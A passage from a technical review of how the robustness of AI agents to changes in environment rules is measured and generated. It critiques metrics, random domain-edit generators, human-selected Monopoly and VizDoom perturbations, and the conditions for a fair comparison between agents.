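| Novelty impact | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steps to adapt | 66,400 | 701,760 | 252,000 | 127,200 |
| Final success rate | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Change in time per task | 168.7 | 90.9 | 142.5 | 103.3 |

With the fence, the hybrid agent lost less performance than the transfer agent and recovered more than ten times as fast, but its new solution added almost twice as much time to the task. Which agent looks better therefore depends on the metric. Goel and colleagues conclude that hybrid agents adapted faster to every change, but in their own results for the fire, the transfer agent needed half as many steps as the hybrid agent.

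For the metric in the last row, the printed formula subtracts the time after the change from the time before it, so a positive number would mean that the agent became faster. But in the results, lower values are marked as better, and changes that create extra work have large positive values. These results make sense only if the subtraction is reversed. Someone who reimplemented the metric from the printed formula would get the opposite sign.

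An agent's measured time to adapt depends on how adaptation is defined. Goel and colleagues require, among other conditions, a success rate of at least 90% over the last five training periods of 4,800 steps each. No agent can meet this in under 24,000 steps, even if the change doesn't affect its performance. Time can also be measured in steps, actions or processor time, which may rank agents differently because a planner can compute for a long while without taking a step.

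Success rates can also hide missed opportunities. One change added a chest containing everything needed for the pogo stick. The transfer agents already succeeded almost every time, so their success rate could hardly improve, and only their time per task showed a small gain, of 3 or 3.5. The hybrid agents had no reason to look for the chest because their old plan still worked. Goel and colleagues left the hybrid agents' results blank. A score based only on loss would make these agents look perfectly robust, although they overlooked an easier solution.

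The three sets of metrics cover different quantities:

| Quantity | SAIL-ON | NovGrid | NovelGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final competence | APTI, but only relative to the baseline | Asymptotic adaptive performance | Success rate after adaptation |
| Loss | NRP, mixed with the agent's original lead or deficit | None | Novelty impact |
| Speed of recovery | Initial scores compared with later ones | Adaptive efficiency, one-shot performance | Time to adapt |
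| Advantage over a reference agent | PTI | Resilience, relative to random behaviour | None |

A study can avoid most of these ambiguities by publishing eight raw averages: the scores of the agent and the baseline before the change, over the whole period after it, and in the first tenth and last tenth of that period. These are enough to calculate all five SAIL-ON ratios and each agent's own loss.

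### Changes to the goal itself

Comparing an agent's scores before and after a change assumes that both scores measure the same thing. Dannenhauer and colleagues' definition assumes a performance measure that is independent of the environment. Balloch and colleagues leave changes of goal and reward to future work. T-SAL allows such changes, and Molineaux and colleagues define a goal change as any perturbation that replaces the performance calculation.

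One T-SAL example is meant to reward an agent for lasting without winning or losing. It adds a clock to the domain and uses the time as the score. But the formula omits the agent variable, ?AG, which T-SAL requires in every performance calculation. All agents share one clock, so they all get the same score, and nothing stops the clock when an agent wins. A working version would need a separate clock for each agent that stops when that agent wins or loses.

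Even with this correction, the scores before and after would be in different units. An agent might score −0.05 in squared angle before the change and 300 in time units after it. The difference between them is meaningless, and so is NRP, which divides a score on the new scale by one on the old scale. PTI still works if the new scores are positive, because it compares two agents on the new scale.

A score can also keep the same units while its meaning changes. Holder and colleagues illustrate goal changes with a version of chess in which a player must capture one piece of each type to win. An agent's win rate is a percentage in both standard chess and this version. If it drops from 80% to 40% after the change, the agent may have adapted poorly, or the new winning condition may be harder to meet.

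SAIL-ON's category of goal changes mainly covered changes to other agents' goals, such as giving an opponent a new objective. Such changes are awkward to express in T-SAL because one formula scores every agent. To change only the opponent's goal, a researcher would have to write a formula that treats the opponent as a special case.

NovelGym allows changes in action costs, which cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a step costs 1 and breaking a tree costs 5, as in Goel and colleagues' illustration. An agent that takes ten steps and breaks two trees has a total cost of 20. If the cost of breaking a tree rises to 10, the same behaviour costs 30, so the agent appears to have become 50% worse. It might then find a solution with sixteen steps and one tree, which costs 26. That is 6 more than the original total but 4 less than its old behaviour would now cost.

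The second comparison is the useful one, and researchers can make it if they have recorded the agent's original runs. They apply the new performance function to those runs and use the result as the score before the change. This is possible in principle because T-SAL assumes that a performance function works in any state, but the old states must contain the quantities used to compute the new function. The original cart-pole domain has no clock, so in the clock example the researcher would have to add one before the first test.

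## How can changes to an environment's rules be generated at random?

A program can change an environment's rules at random if it has a formal description of the rules and a list of permitted edits. It picks one of these edits at random, applies it to the description and checks whether the result makes a useful test, since a random edit can easily produce contradictory rules or a change that no agent will ever encounter.

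### Edits to a domain description

T-SAL calls each of these edits an R-transformation, or rule change. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 of them in four groups:

| Group | Edits | What they add, remove or change |
|---|---|---|
| State space | 10 | Object types, links between types, constants, properties and axioms |
| Performer control | 6 | Actions, with their preconditions and effects |
| Instantaneous environment change | 8 | Events, with their triggers, effects, probability and frequency |
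| Durative natural change | 6 | Processes, with their conditions and the continuous changes they cause |

An event happens at one moment without any agent choosing it. An axiom defines one property, such as whether a pole is upright, in terms of others. Twenty-eight of the edits form 14 pairs, in which one edit adds something and the other removes it. The remaining two edits change an event's probability or frequency.

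Each edit is small, so a meaningful change usually takes several. In one of Molineaux and colleagues' examples, a "gravitational jump" makes the poles in cart-pole lurch every 20 time units. It takes seven rule changes:

- One edit adds a clock to the domain.
- Two more add a process and make it advance the clock.
- Another two add an event and trigger it when the clock passes 20.
- The last two give the event its effects, which increase a pole's angle by 5 and reset the clock to zero.

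A scenario change then starts the clock at a random value between 0 and 20, so the first jump comes at an unpredictable time.

This description is ambiguous when there are several carts. The event applies to one cart at a time and resets the clock that triggers it. Either all the poles jump together, or the event for one cart resets the clock before the other poles can jump, depending on how the simulator handles simultaneous events. T-SAL does not yet specify this.

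The order of the edits also matters, because T-SAL applies each one to the result of the previous one. If a program adds the trigger before the event exists, the definition leaves the domain unchanged and reports no error. The event is then added without a trigger and would presumably fire constantly.

A randomly drawn change can also make the domain invalid. For example, removing the pole's angle leaves behind the process that updates it, which then refers to a property that no longer exists. T-SAL's legality rules would catch this mistake.

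They would not catch a change that is legal but has no effect, such as the printed version of the action for switching to a nearby cart. Its preconditions require both that the agent does not yet control the new cart and that it does. The second requirement was probably meant to be an effect of the action. As printed, no agent can ever switch carts, so the environment plays as it did before. A program that draws preconditions at random will sometimes produce the same kind of contradiction, and needs a way to detect it.

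### The number of domains one edit away

Dannenhauer and colleagues built their 2022 generator for PDDL+, a version of PDDL that includes events and continuous processes. The generator has 24 types of edit, some larger than T-SAL's. For example, a single edit can add a complete action with its preconditions and effects, whereas T-SAL creates an empty action and fills it with further edits.

They estimated how many new domains a single edit could produce from three domains of the 2018 International Planning Competition:

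| Original domain | Estimated lower bound |
|---|---|
| Data Network (processing data on connected servers) | 1,570,323 |
| Termes (robots that build structures from blocks) | 42,794 |
| Snake (based on the video game) | 48,573 |

Their formula has 13 terms, but two of them supply about 99% of each total:

*N* ≈ 2 × [*c*(*c* − 1)/2]² + 4 × *a* × *c* × *v*

Here *a* is the number of actions and events in the domain, *v* is the number of numerical values the program can choose from (set to 100), and *c* is the number of possible conditions. A numerical property contributes six conditions, because it can be less than, greater than or equal to a value, and each comparison can be negated. A predicate, a statement that is either true or false, contributes two.

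The squared term counts new actions and new events, each with two preconditions and two effects. The other term counts four ways of altering an existing action or event, such as adding an effect or a precondition. Dannenhauer and colleagues do not give *c* and *a*, but their total for Data Network is consistent with 42 conditions and five actions. With those values, the two terms are 2 × 861² = 1,482,642 and 4 × 5 × 42 × 100 = 84,000.

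These totals may not be lower bounds. The formula undercounts because it ignores which objects a condition refers to, so "server A sends to server B" and "server B sends to server A" count as one condition. It also overcounts because it multiplies every added precondition by 100 numerical values. A predicate has no number to vary, so the formula counts the same edit 100 times.

The totals are still a rough guide to size. Two successive edits to Data Network would give over two trillion ordered combinations, far more than anyone could inspect by hand.

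### Relevance, noticeability and controllability

To find useful tests in such a space, Dannenhauer and colleagues look for *learnable* changes, meaning those that an agent has both a reason and an opportunity to learn about. They give three conditions. *E*(*π*, *s*, *W*) is the expected performance of policy *π* from starting state *s* in environment *W*. The original environment is *O* and the modified one is *M*.

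A change is *relevant* if it affects performance. Formally, some policy *π* and some starting state *s* must satisfy

*E*(*π*, *s*, *O*) ≠ *E*(*π*, *s*, *M*).

This excludes the impossible cart-switching action but very little else, because a change is relevant if it affects even one policy, however poor. For example, doubling gravity in cart-pole is relevant because a policy that always pushes left will drop the pole at a different time.

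A change is *noticeable* if it leads to different observations. There must be a policy and a set *T* of possible histories, all of the same length, such that

Σ *P*(*T* | *s*, *M*) > 1 − *ε* and Σ *P*(*T* | *s*, *O*) < *ε*,

where *ε* is a small number and each sum covers all starting states. The intention is that an agent following this policy will almost always experience a history from *T* in the modified environment, and almost never in the original.

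The sums do not quite express this, because they add up probabilities from different starting states without averaging them. Suppose there are 100 starting states, and the telltale histories have a 1% chance of occurring from each. The probabilities add up to 1, so the change passes the test for the modified environment, although an agent would see it in only 1% of runs. Weighting each term by the probability of starting in that state would fix this.

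A change is *controllable* if an agent can gain by changing its behaviour. In words, some policy *π*′ must perform better in the modified environment than *π*\*, the optimal policy for the original. But the printed formula asks only that

*E*(*π*\*, *s*, *M*) ≤ *E*(*π*′, *s*, *M*) for every *s*.

The old policy *π*\* satisfies this itself, because it performs exactly as well as itself. Every change is therefore controllable. The part of the formula that should define *π*\* as optimal has a similar error, since it compares each policy with itself. The intended definition is presumably:

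- *E*(*π*\*, *s*, *O*) ≥ *E*(*π*, *s*, *O*) for every policy *π* and every starting state *s*, and
- *E*(*π*′, *s*, *M*) ≥ *E*(*π*\*, *s*, *M*) for every starting state *s*, with a strict inequality (>) for at least one.

Requiring a strict improvement from every starting state would be too demanding, because in some states the game is already over or lost.

With this correction, controllability can exclude harmless changes that meet the relevance criterion. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues tested a look-ahead agent in cart-pole and found that altered gravity did not lower its score. If the agent already gets the maximum score, no other policy can beat it, so the change in gravity is not controllable. A limit on the number of pushes is controllable, because an agent that saves its pushes can keep the pole up longer than one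 that pushes at every step.

The corrected definition is still ambiguous, because many policies can be optimal in the original environment and may differ only in what they do after observations that never occur there. For example, one policy might respond sensibly when a pole suddenly lurches, while another might stop balancing it. Both are optimal in the original environment, where the pole never lurches, but only the second leaves room for improvement after the change. Whether a change counts as controllable therefore depends on which optimal policy the researcher picks. Naming a specific reference policy would remove this ambiguity, but the result would depend on that policy as well as on the change.

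The filters are also stricter than a robustness test needs. Dannenhauer and colleagues give the example of an unobservable event that destroys an agent before it can respond. They are right that an agent cannot learn from this, but the example contradicts their claim that unlearnable changes have no effect on agents. An agent might survive such an event by luck, or because it always kept away from the dangerous area, and a researcher studying how agents withstand changes might want to know that.

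### The Data Network experiment

Checking the conditions exactly would require comparing all possible policies, so Dannenhauer and colleagues aim only to approximate the conditions. They tested relevance in Data Network and left controllability for future work. They did not test noticeability separately, because agents in this domain can observe everything.

The program generated 136 modified versions of the domain. For each one, it created ten problems from one of the competition's problem files and added facts to the starting state so that the agent could use the changed action immediately. A planner then produced two plans for each problem, one based on the modified rules and one on the original rules. The program simulated both plans under the modified rules and compared their costs. The change counted as relevant if the costs differed on any of the ten problems.

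Because the added facts made it more likely that a change would have an effect, the researchers repeated the comparison on the competition's own problems. All 136 changes had some effect on these too. The average cost in the unmodified domain was 647. A few changes made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had only a small effect, and a few made them slightly harder.

The 136 changes make up about one 11,500th of the estimated space. The program made only one of the 24 types of edit, adding an effect to an existing action or event, and it required the new effect to refer to things the action already mentions. By the formula above, adding an effect accounts for 5 × 42 × 100 = 21,000 of the possible domains. If the program gave each new effect a single probability instead of trying 100, only 210 combinations of action and effect would remain, which is close to the number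 tested.

The program searched through all the one-step changes of this kind and tested every one it found, rather than drawing them at random. The experiment therefore shows that a program can produce many changes that affect a planner, but it does not show that a program can find good ones by sampling when there are too many possible changes to list.

The procedure also differs from the formal definition of relevance, because it compared two plans in the same environment, while the definition compares the same policy in two environments. If the plan based on the modified rules has a lower cost, then an agent can gain by learning about the change. This is much closer to controllability, so the experiment may have tested more than the paper claims.

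However, this interpretation depends on the planner. A planner that finds the lowest-cost plan can never do worse when given the true rules. But many planners stop at the first acceptable plan, and these might return a different plan after any edit, even an irrelevant one. The experiment had no control for this. A simple control would be to rewrite the domain without changing its meaning, for example by reordering the actions, and count how often the plan's cost changes.

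The changes that made problems easier are also of limited use for testing robustness. An added effect can give the agent something it would otherwise have to work for, but the old plan may still succeed. The chest of materials in NovelGym was similar, because an agent could ignore it and do no worse than before.

### Does the generator choose without bias?

Dannenhauer and colleagues claim that their generator "selects transformations without bias" because it excludes no possible alteration. In the experiment, however, it used only one of the 24 types of edit. Even a generator that used all 24 and gave every resulting domain an equal chance would be biased by how the original domain was written.

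Splitting the three totals into their main parts shows this. The numbers of conditions and actions below are inferred from the printed totals.

| | Data Network | Termes | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible conditions | 42 | 12 | 16 |
| Actions | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| New actions and events | 1,482,642 (94%) | 8,712 (20%) | 28,800 (59%) |
| Four edits to existing actions | 84,000 (5%) | 33,600 (79%) | 19,200 (40%) |

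A uniform draw would almost always add a new action or event to Data Network, but would usually alter an existing action in Termes. This unintended difference between the tests would make an agent that copes well with new actions but badly with altered ones look robust in Data Network and fragile in Termes.

The proportions can also change with how a game is described, even if the game itself stays the same. If Termes were written with six extra predicates that play no part in any rule, the robots would behave exactly as before, but the number of possible conditions would double to 24. The share of new actions and events would rise from 20% to 69%.

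The number of available values has a similar effect. If the program could choose from 1,000 values instead of 100, edits to existing actions would make up 97% of the space for the original Termes.

The list of available edits also affects how many edits a change takes. The 2022 generator can change the value of an effect directly, so doubling the force of a push takes one edit. In T-SAL it takes two, because a program has to remove the old effect and add a new one. A test that allows only one edit would therefore include this change with the 2022 generator but exclude it with T-SAL.

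Researchers can make the probabilities less arbitrary by drawing in two stages. The program would first choose one of the 24 types of edit with equal probability, and then choose an edit of that type. In every domain where all 24 types are possible, a new action or event would come up in an average of 2 out of 24 draws, or about 8%. Equal weighting is still a human decision, and other weights might be better, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

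Small differences between generators can change which program looks best. *On domain generators for the evaluation of action reversibility in STRIPS* (Schwartz, Boockmann and Martin, 2024) studies programs that work out how to undo an action. In its test domains, one action deletes a list of facts, and the program has to find a sequence of actions that restores them all.

In the simplest version, the program must restore the facts in order, so three facts take three actions. Schwartz and colleagues then changed the actions' effects so that restoring a fact deletes all the earlier ones. Three facts now take six actions, and the number of actions grows with the square of the number of facts. A third version adds an action that permanently uses up a token the program will need at the end.

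They compared two simple search methods with programs based on answer set programming, a form of logic programming:

- In the simplest version, both search methods usually beat the logic programs. One of them, depth-first search, follows a single path as far as it can, while the other, breadth-first search, explores all paths one step at a time.
- When restoring a fact deleted the earlier ones, depth-first search was best, and the simpler logic program beat breadth-first search.
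- With the token, the logic programs beat both search methods.

Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the existing generator could easily lead to biased results. Their programs analyse a domain rather than act in it, so the study does not directly measure the robustness of agents. But it shows that a researcher could unintentionally change which program performs best by editing a few lines of a generator.

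### People select the changes: Monopoly and VizDoom

A generator can also produce candidate changes for a person to choose from. Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer tried this in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023), using a generator based on T-SAL for GNOME's Monopoly and for VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom.

A developer first describes the game in T-SAL. The generator then writes at least 100 candidate changes, and the developer reads them, picks a promising one and sometimes combines it with parts of others. Since no T-SAL simulator existed, the developer has to program the change into the actual game. The developer then tests the change on a baseline agent and revises or discards it if the agent's performance hardly changes.

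| Step | VizDoom | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Generate candidates | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Choose one | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Program it into the game | 45 minutes for the first, then 20 | 60 minutes for the first, then 20 |
| Test it | 30–60 minutes | 1–2 hours |
| Revise it | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Bercasio and colleagues report that each change takes two to four hours overall, not counting the time needed to describe the game. At that rate, 100 changes would take 200 to 400 hours. Much of this is computing time for the tests, but someone still has to read the candidates and write code for every change.

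Describing the game was the hardest step. In the T-SAL version of Monopoly, a player who rolled doubles got an extra turn. The generator therefore proposed changes to this rule, even though the simulator did not have it.

In the Monopoly experiment, a baseline agent trained by reinforcement learning played against three identical opponents. Before any change, it won an average of 6,943 out of 10,000 games, with a standard deviation of 45.66 wins across 20 seeds. If the agent won each game independently with probability 0.6943, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.6943 × 0.3057) ≈ 46.1. The seeds therefore added no visible variation beyond chance.

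Bercasio and colleagues then tested each change with three seeds (5, 10 and 999) and 10,000 games per seed. They label the results absolute win rates, but the figures must be relative changes, because an agent that wins 69% of its games cannot lose 99.9 percentage points. The table shows six of the changes, with approximate win rates calculated from the three-seed averages.

| Change | Relative change in wins | Win rate |
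|---|---|---|
| None | | 69% |
| Players owe rent only if the owner is in jail | −99.9% | 0.07% |
| The last bidder in an auction cannot collect money | −96% | 3% |
| Players move only when they roll doubles | −27% to −29% | 50% |
| Players gain $25 at the end of each turn | −26% to −28% | 51% |
| Players gain $1,000 for passing Go | −20% to −22% | 55% |
| Players lose $500 for passing Go | +4% to +5% | 73% |

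The win rate of 0.07% is hard to interpret. Four equally good players would each win about 25% of decided games, so the baseline did far worse than an average player. It may have relied on rent more than its opponents did, but many games may also have ended with no winner, because few players go bankrupt without rent. The opponents' win rates would help distinguish these explanations.

The results cover twelve changes, numbered 0 to 11, but the descriptions stop at number 8. The three undescribed changes altered the number of wins by about +15%, −49% and −21%. Another group could not recreate them from the published descriptions.

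In VizDoom, the baseline agent won 991 of 1,000 games before any change. Bercasio and colleagues then ran 1,000 games with each of six changes:

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| The game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| The player loses 1 health point after shifting position | 31.5% |
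| The player loses 2 health points after rotating | 0.4% |
| The game turns the player a further 15 degrees left after each rotation | 0.0% |

The baseline's win rate of zero after the last change shows only that the old policy fails. The agent normally turns in steps of 45 degrees. After the change, a left turn should move it 60 degrees and a right turn 30 degrees, so it could still aim in twelve directions instead of the original eight. An agent that learned this might do well, so a controllability test would have been useful here.

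Bercasio and colleagues write in one place that their method removes human bias and in another that it only reduces it. The generator may well produce changes that a developer would not have thought of, but the developer still chooses among them and keeps those that have a large effect on one particular agent.

The threshold for a useful change in Monopoly was also low. A change counted as having "low viability", the weakest of three grades, if it altered the number of wins by more than 0.66%, which is one standard deviation. A change with no effect would exceed this by chance in about a third of tournaments. The published effects are all much larger, so the low threshold did not distort them, but another group that copied it could easily accept changes that do nothing.

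Selecting changes that defeat the baseline causes a more serious problem when researchers also compare other agents with that baseline. Suppose the baseline and a new agent each cope with 70% of random changes, and their failures are unrelated. If researchers keep only the changes that defeat the baseline, the baseline's success rate in the final test is zero, while the new agent still succeeds 70% of the time. The new agent looks far more robust, although the two are equally robust. Researchers can avoid this by selecting changes with one agent and using a different one as the baseline, or by reporting results for the discarded changes too.

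### The closed-world objection

Boult and colleagues object that any such generator draws from a closed world, however carefully its probabilities are chosen. They prefer an *implicit* theory, which tests whether a given input is novel without needing a way to produce novel inputs. They compare this to describing a shape with an equation such as *f*(*x*, *y*) = 0, which determines whether any given point lies on the shape even if there is no procedure for drawing it.

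Dannenhauer and colleagues reply that a space of possible changes can contain novelty if it is too large to list in advance. A random draw from it can then still surprise the people who built the agent.

This reply works better for long sequences of edits than for single ones. A computer can easily list the 1.6 million domains one edit away from Data Network, and the experiment listed the 136 it tested. T-SAL's space is infinite, because T-SAL puts no limit on the number of edits and lets actions and events create new objects during play.

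However, an infinite space of changes can still leave out some kinds of change. For example, no sequence of T-SAL edits of any length will produce a broken sensor. A developer with access to the generator could also train an agent on millions of its draws. The agent might then handle new draws well because they resemble its training, but still fail at a different kind of change.

The two positions are compatible if researchers limit their claims. Boult and colleagues accept that a constructive model can be consistent with their definition, and a change from a closed space can still be new to an agent that has not met it. A random test can therefore support conclusions only about robustness to the kinds of change its generator can produce.

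An older project, proposed by Pell in *METAGAME* (1992), made this limit part of its design. It challenged researchers to write programs that could play previously unseen games. A public generator would produce new games from a class specified in advance, and the programs would receive the rules and compete against each other. Pell was concerned that in most game-playing research, humans analyzed the game and built the results into the program. In his doctoral thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), he argues that strong play in an unknown game is evidence that the program did the analysis itself.

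A companion report, *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games*, presents the generator. Its class of games covers most aspects of chess, shogi, Chinese chess and draughts. The generator draws features such as board size, piece complexity and types of movement from probability distributions that the user can set. This makes the bias visible, because anyone who thinks the boards are too small can identify the setting that causes it.

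METAGAME tests something different from robustness, though. The programs receive the complete rules of each new game, whereas an agent in a perturbation test usually has to discover what has changed. METAGAME also generates whole games rather than changes to a familiar one, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

*AutoEnv* (2025) takes a similar approach with a much wider range of worlds. It describes an environment as a combination of three distributions, which cover how the world changes, what the agent observes and what reward it receives. Because observations have their own distribution, the framework can vary them, which T-SAL cannot do. Generating an environment costs $4.12 on average, so 100 environments cost about $400, while making 100 changes with the human-in-the-loop method would take hundreds of hours.

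The project's dataset contains 36 environments with 358 validated levels. Seven language models achieved between 12% and 49% of the normalized reward. The researchers also tested eight methods for learning from experience, and found that the benefit of any single method fell quickly as they added more environments. A method that succeeds in a few environments may therefore do so because of the particular environments chosen.

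These results concern performance and learning across different environments, so they do not show how much an agent's performance drops when one familiar environment changes. Measuring that drop would require pairs of environments that differ in a single respect. *AutoEnv*'s three-part description could be a good basis for such pairs, since a program could keep the rules and the reward fixed and change only the observations.

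## When is the same perturbation a fair test of different agents?

A generator can put two agents into the same altered world and still test them unequally. Blocks that move at double speed are new to an agent that has only seen slow ones, but not to an agent that trained with blocks of many speeds. Researchers disagree about whether these two agents have faced the same novelty.

### Novelty for an agent and novelty in an environment

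Boult and colleagues define novelty by what an agent has experienced. Their definition uses a complete record of the world states the agent has been through, which they call its experience tensor. A world *w*′ is a *world novelty* for the agent if

min *D*(*w*, *w*′) > *δ*,

where *D* measures how dissimilar two worlds are for the task, *δ* is a threshold, and the minimum covers every world *w* in the record.

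Suppose that *D* is the difference in gravity and *δ* is 1. Agent A has balanced poles only at a gravity of 9.8, while agent B has also practised at 12. A test at 12.5 is novel for agent A, whose closest experience is 2.7 away, but not for agent B, whose closest is 0.5 away. Novelty is judged from a record of experience kept outside the agent, so a gravity of 12 does not become novel again if agent B forgets its practice.

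Boult and colleagues apply the same test to what reaches the agent through its sensors, and call the result *observation novelty*. *Agent novelty* means that the agent itself classifies an input as new. One kind of novelty can occur without another. For example, if cart-pole contained a second cart that the agent could not see and that never affected the first, a change to the second cart would be a world novelty but not an observation novelty.

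For Molineaux and colleagues, novelty is the difference between an original environment and a modified one. It doesn't occur at a particular time or depend on any agent, so raising gravity from 9.8 to 12.5 is the same perturbation for agents A and B. Their argument for this definition can be laid out as follows:

1. To compare the robustness of two agents, a researcher has to give them the same novelty.
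2. If novelty depends on experience, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences.
3. Different agents rarely have identical experiences.
4. A definition based on experience therefore cannot support comparisons between agents.
5. The difference between two environments is the same whatever an agent has experienced, so a definition based on environments can support them.

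Agents don't need identical experiences for a perturbation to test them fairly, just as two students can fairly sit the same exam after reading different books, as long as neither has seen the questions. In the gravity example, a test at 15 is 5.2 away from agent A's closest experience and 3 away from agent B's, so it is novel for both. It is still a larger change for agent A, and a researcher who knew only the environments would not know this.

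The argument does show that researchers need a way to identify a perturbation without referring to an agent. Otherwise they could not say that agents A and B took the same test. But the same test is not necessarily fair to both agents. Molineaux and colleagues accept that definitions based on an agent's experience can show how prepared it is for a new challenge, and a fair comparison needs that information too.

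### The flipped map

NovelGym (Goel et al.) also treats novelty as relative to the agent. Its example is a perturbation that flips the layout of a grid world. In a grid with six columns, mirroring the layout moves a crafting table from column 2 to column 5. An agent that memorised the layout walks to column 2 and finds nothing there, but an agent that navigates by laser ranging measures the distance to the table and goes to it, so it may not encounter any novelty.

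This is an illustration, not an experiment, and "may not" is the right wording. A neural network that always had the table on its left during training might not respond correctly to a reading from the right, even with perfect sensors. But if the original scenario generator already placed the table at random, the flipped layout would be ordinary variation, and memorising one layout would never have worked.

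Whether the flipped map is unfair to the agent that memorised the layout depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Someone choosing a warehouse robot needs to know which one will still work after the shelves move. For that purpose the test is fair, and the advantage of laser ranging is part of what it should measure.

The same test is misleading if the researcher wants to know which agent is better at adapting, because the ranging agent may never have had to adapt. Goel and colleagues recommend controlling for such differences by comparing each agent with one of similar capabilities that does not try to handle novelty. In this invented example, each agent's twin has the same sensors and training but no method for adapting:

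| | Before the flip | After the flip | Twin after the flip | Gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a memorised map | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Agent with laser ranging | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The ranging agent is more robust, and the agent with the map adapts better on this test. A single shared baseline, as in SAIL-ON, cannot separate these two findings.

Boult and colleagues' concept of regret is another way to separate them. Regret is the loss from an agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. They distinguish regret in the world, which only an observer with access to the true state can calculate, from regret in observation space, which can be measured against the best agent with the same observations. Suppose an invisible pendulum sometimes knocks the pole over. An agent that cannot see the pendulum may have high regret in the world but none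 in observation space, because no policy could have done better with its sensors. Researchers can therefore use regret in the world for the warehouse question and regret in observation space to compare how well agents use what they observe. However, researchers know the best policy only for very simple environments.

Defining novelty relative to an agent can also make it too easy to excuse the agent from a test. Goel and colleagues left out the hybrid agents' results for NovelGym's chest, arguing that the chest was not a novelty for agents that adapt only when an action fails. But they define something as novel if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows, which was true of the chest. Boult and colleagues' term *ignored novelty*, for something new that the agent does not recognise as new, describes this case more accurately.

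### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has several conditions, and a generator can guarantee only some of them.

| Condition | Can a generator guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Same distribution of environments | Yes, if everyone uses the same specification and sampling procedure |
| Same draws | Yes for perturbations and starting states, but not for everything that happens afterwards |
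| Same information and interface | No |
| Same budget for adapting | No, the test protocol has to set it |
| Comparable prior exposure | Only for training that uses the generator |
| No domain tailored to one kind of agent | No |

Researchers can miss most of these conditions even when fairness is their aim. Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, in *NovelGridworlds*, warn that researchers tend to use domains tailored to their own agents, which prevents fair comparison. They built their crafting world to avoid this and tested two agents in it, a planner and a reinforcement-learning agent:

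| | Planner | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Fence, irrelevant object, axe | Shuffled actions, deadly walls, doubled materials |
| Tasks | Four | One |
| Preparation | A description of how the world works | About 2 million steps of training |
| Experience after the change | Five episodes | About 2 million steps |
| Main score | Cost of actions relative to before | Success rate |

The planner reached its goal in every episode, while the learning agent's success rate ranged from 0% with the deadly walls to 80% with shuffled actions. These results do not show which agent is more robust, because the two agents had no perturbation in common and very different numbers of steps. In the simplest task, the planner took an average of 123 steps per episode after the fence appeared, or about 615 in five episodes. The learning agent had over 3,000 times as many. The researchers presented the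 learning agent's runs as a demonstration of the software.

Two agents can face quite different tests under the same perturbation if each gets separate random draws, as the shuffled actions show. The learning agent had five actions, and the perturbation randomly exchanged their effects. If all 120 possible orders are equally likely, one changes nothing, ten swap only two actions and 44 change all five. The researchers suspected that some trials had swapped only two actions, and found that performance dropped sharply when all five changed. In ten trials, all five would change about four times on average, but two or six times would not be unusual. Paired tests, in which all agents face the same draws, remove this source of luck.

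Agents that share a seed still go through different episodes, because their actions soon lead them to different states, where different random events can occur. This difference results from the agents' own choices, so a fair test cannot remove it.

A fair test gives each agent the same information and interface. T-SAL doesn't specify what an agent observes, so one laboratory could give its agent the pole's exact angle while another gives its agent a camera image. An earlier formalism by Molineaux and Dannenhauer used partially observable Markov decision processes, which include a function that defines what the agent observes. Researchers who use T-SAL have to publish such a function separately for each agent.

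Differences in observation can matter more than differences in the task. Doctor, Task and colleagues, in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, describe an underwater robot whose developers had tested it in a simulator where every change in its sensor readings meant a real change in the world. In the ocean, noise made the readings vary constantly, so the robot kept revising its plans. It could carry out only the most trivial tasks until its developers grouped similar readings together.

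Agents cannot always have identical sensors either, because a planner takes symbols as input and a neural network takes numbers. NovelGym can translate the same world into both. Its ranging sensor reports the nearest object of each type in eight directions, while its image-like view shows a small square of cells around the agent. The two differ in content as well as format, since the square omits anything far away and the ranging sensor omits all but the nearest objects.

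The translation can also reveal the perturbation. When a change introduced new objects or actions, NovelGym automatically expanded the transfer agents' inputs and available actions. The ranging sensor uses eight numbers per type of object, so a new type adds eight inputs. For the chest, the new action was "approach plastic chest", which is a strong hint that a planner working from a description of the original world does not get.

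A fair test gives agents the same budget and comparable prior exposure to the environment. Fixing the number of episodes after a change does not equalise computation, because a planner may search for minutes between two steps while a trained network responds almost at once. Prior exposure is harder to match because it has no common unit. In NovelGym, the transfer agents trained for 4 million steps in the original world, while the hybrid agents received a written description of its objects and actions, and nobody knows how many training steps that description is equivalent to. Researchers can at least report each agent's budget and prior exposure, and compare the agent with a version of itself that does not adapt.

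**No tailored domain.** T-SAL itself may favour planners, although Molineaux and colleagues did not design it to make planning easy. Its edits change the preconditions and effects of actions, and many planners represent the world in those terms. An agent that stores its knowledge in this form might repair it by changing one line, while a neural network might need to relearn much of its behaviour. SAIL-ON reduced the risk of tailoring by separating evaluators from developers and by using several domains. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a fourth with military relevance.

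### Can researchers measure difficulty in advance?

If researchers could measure how hard a perturbation is before testing any agent, they could choose tests of equal difficulty and would depend less on baselines. SAIL-ON's teams labelled novelties easy, medium or hard, and Doctor and colleagues looked for a measure of difficulty that could apply to every domain.

They distinguish complexity, which describes the space of possibilities, from difficulty, which describes the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. They also divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists without any agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills, plans and goals. A large rock adds to the intrinsic complexity of a building site, but it is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner and an insignificant one for a robot bulldozer.

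Doctor and colleagues propose three properties to measure:

- *Dimensionality* is the size of the domain, such as the number of possible states and actions.
- *Sparsity* is the rarity of successful paths.
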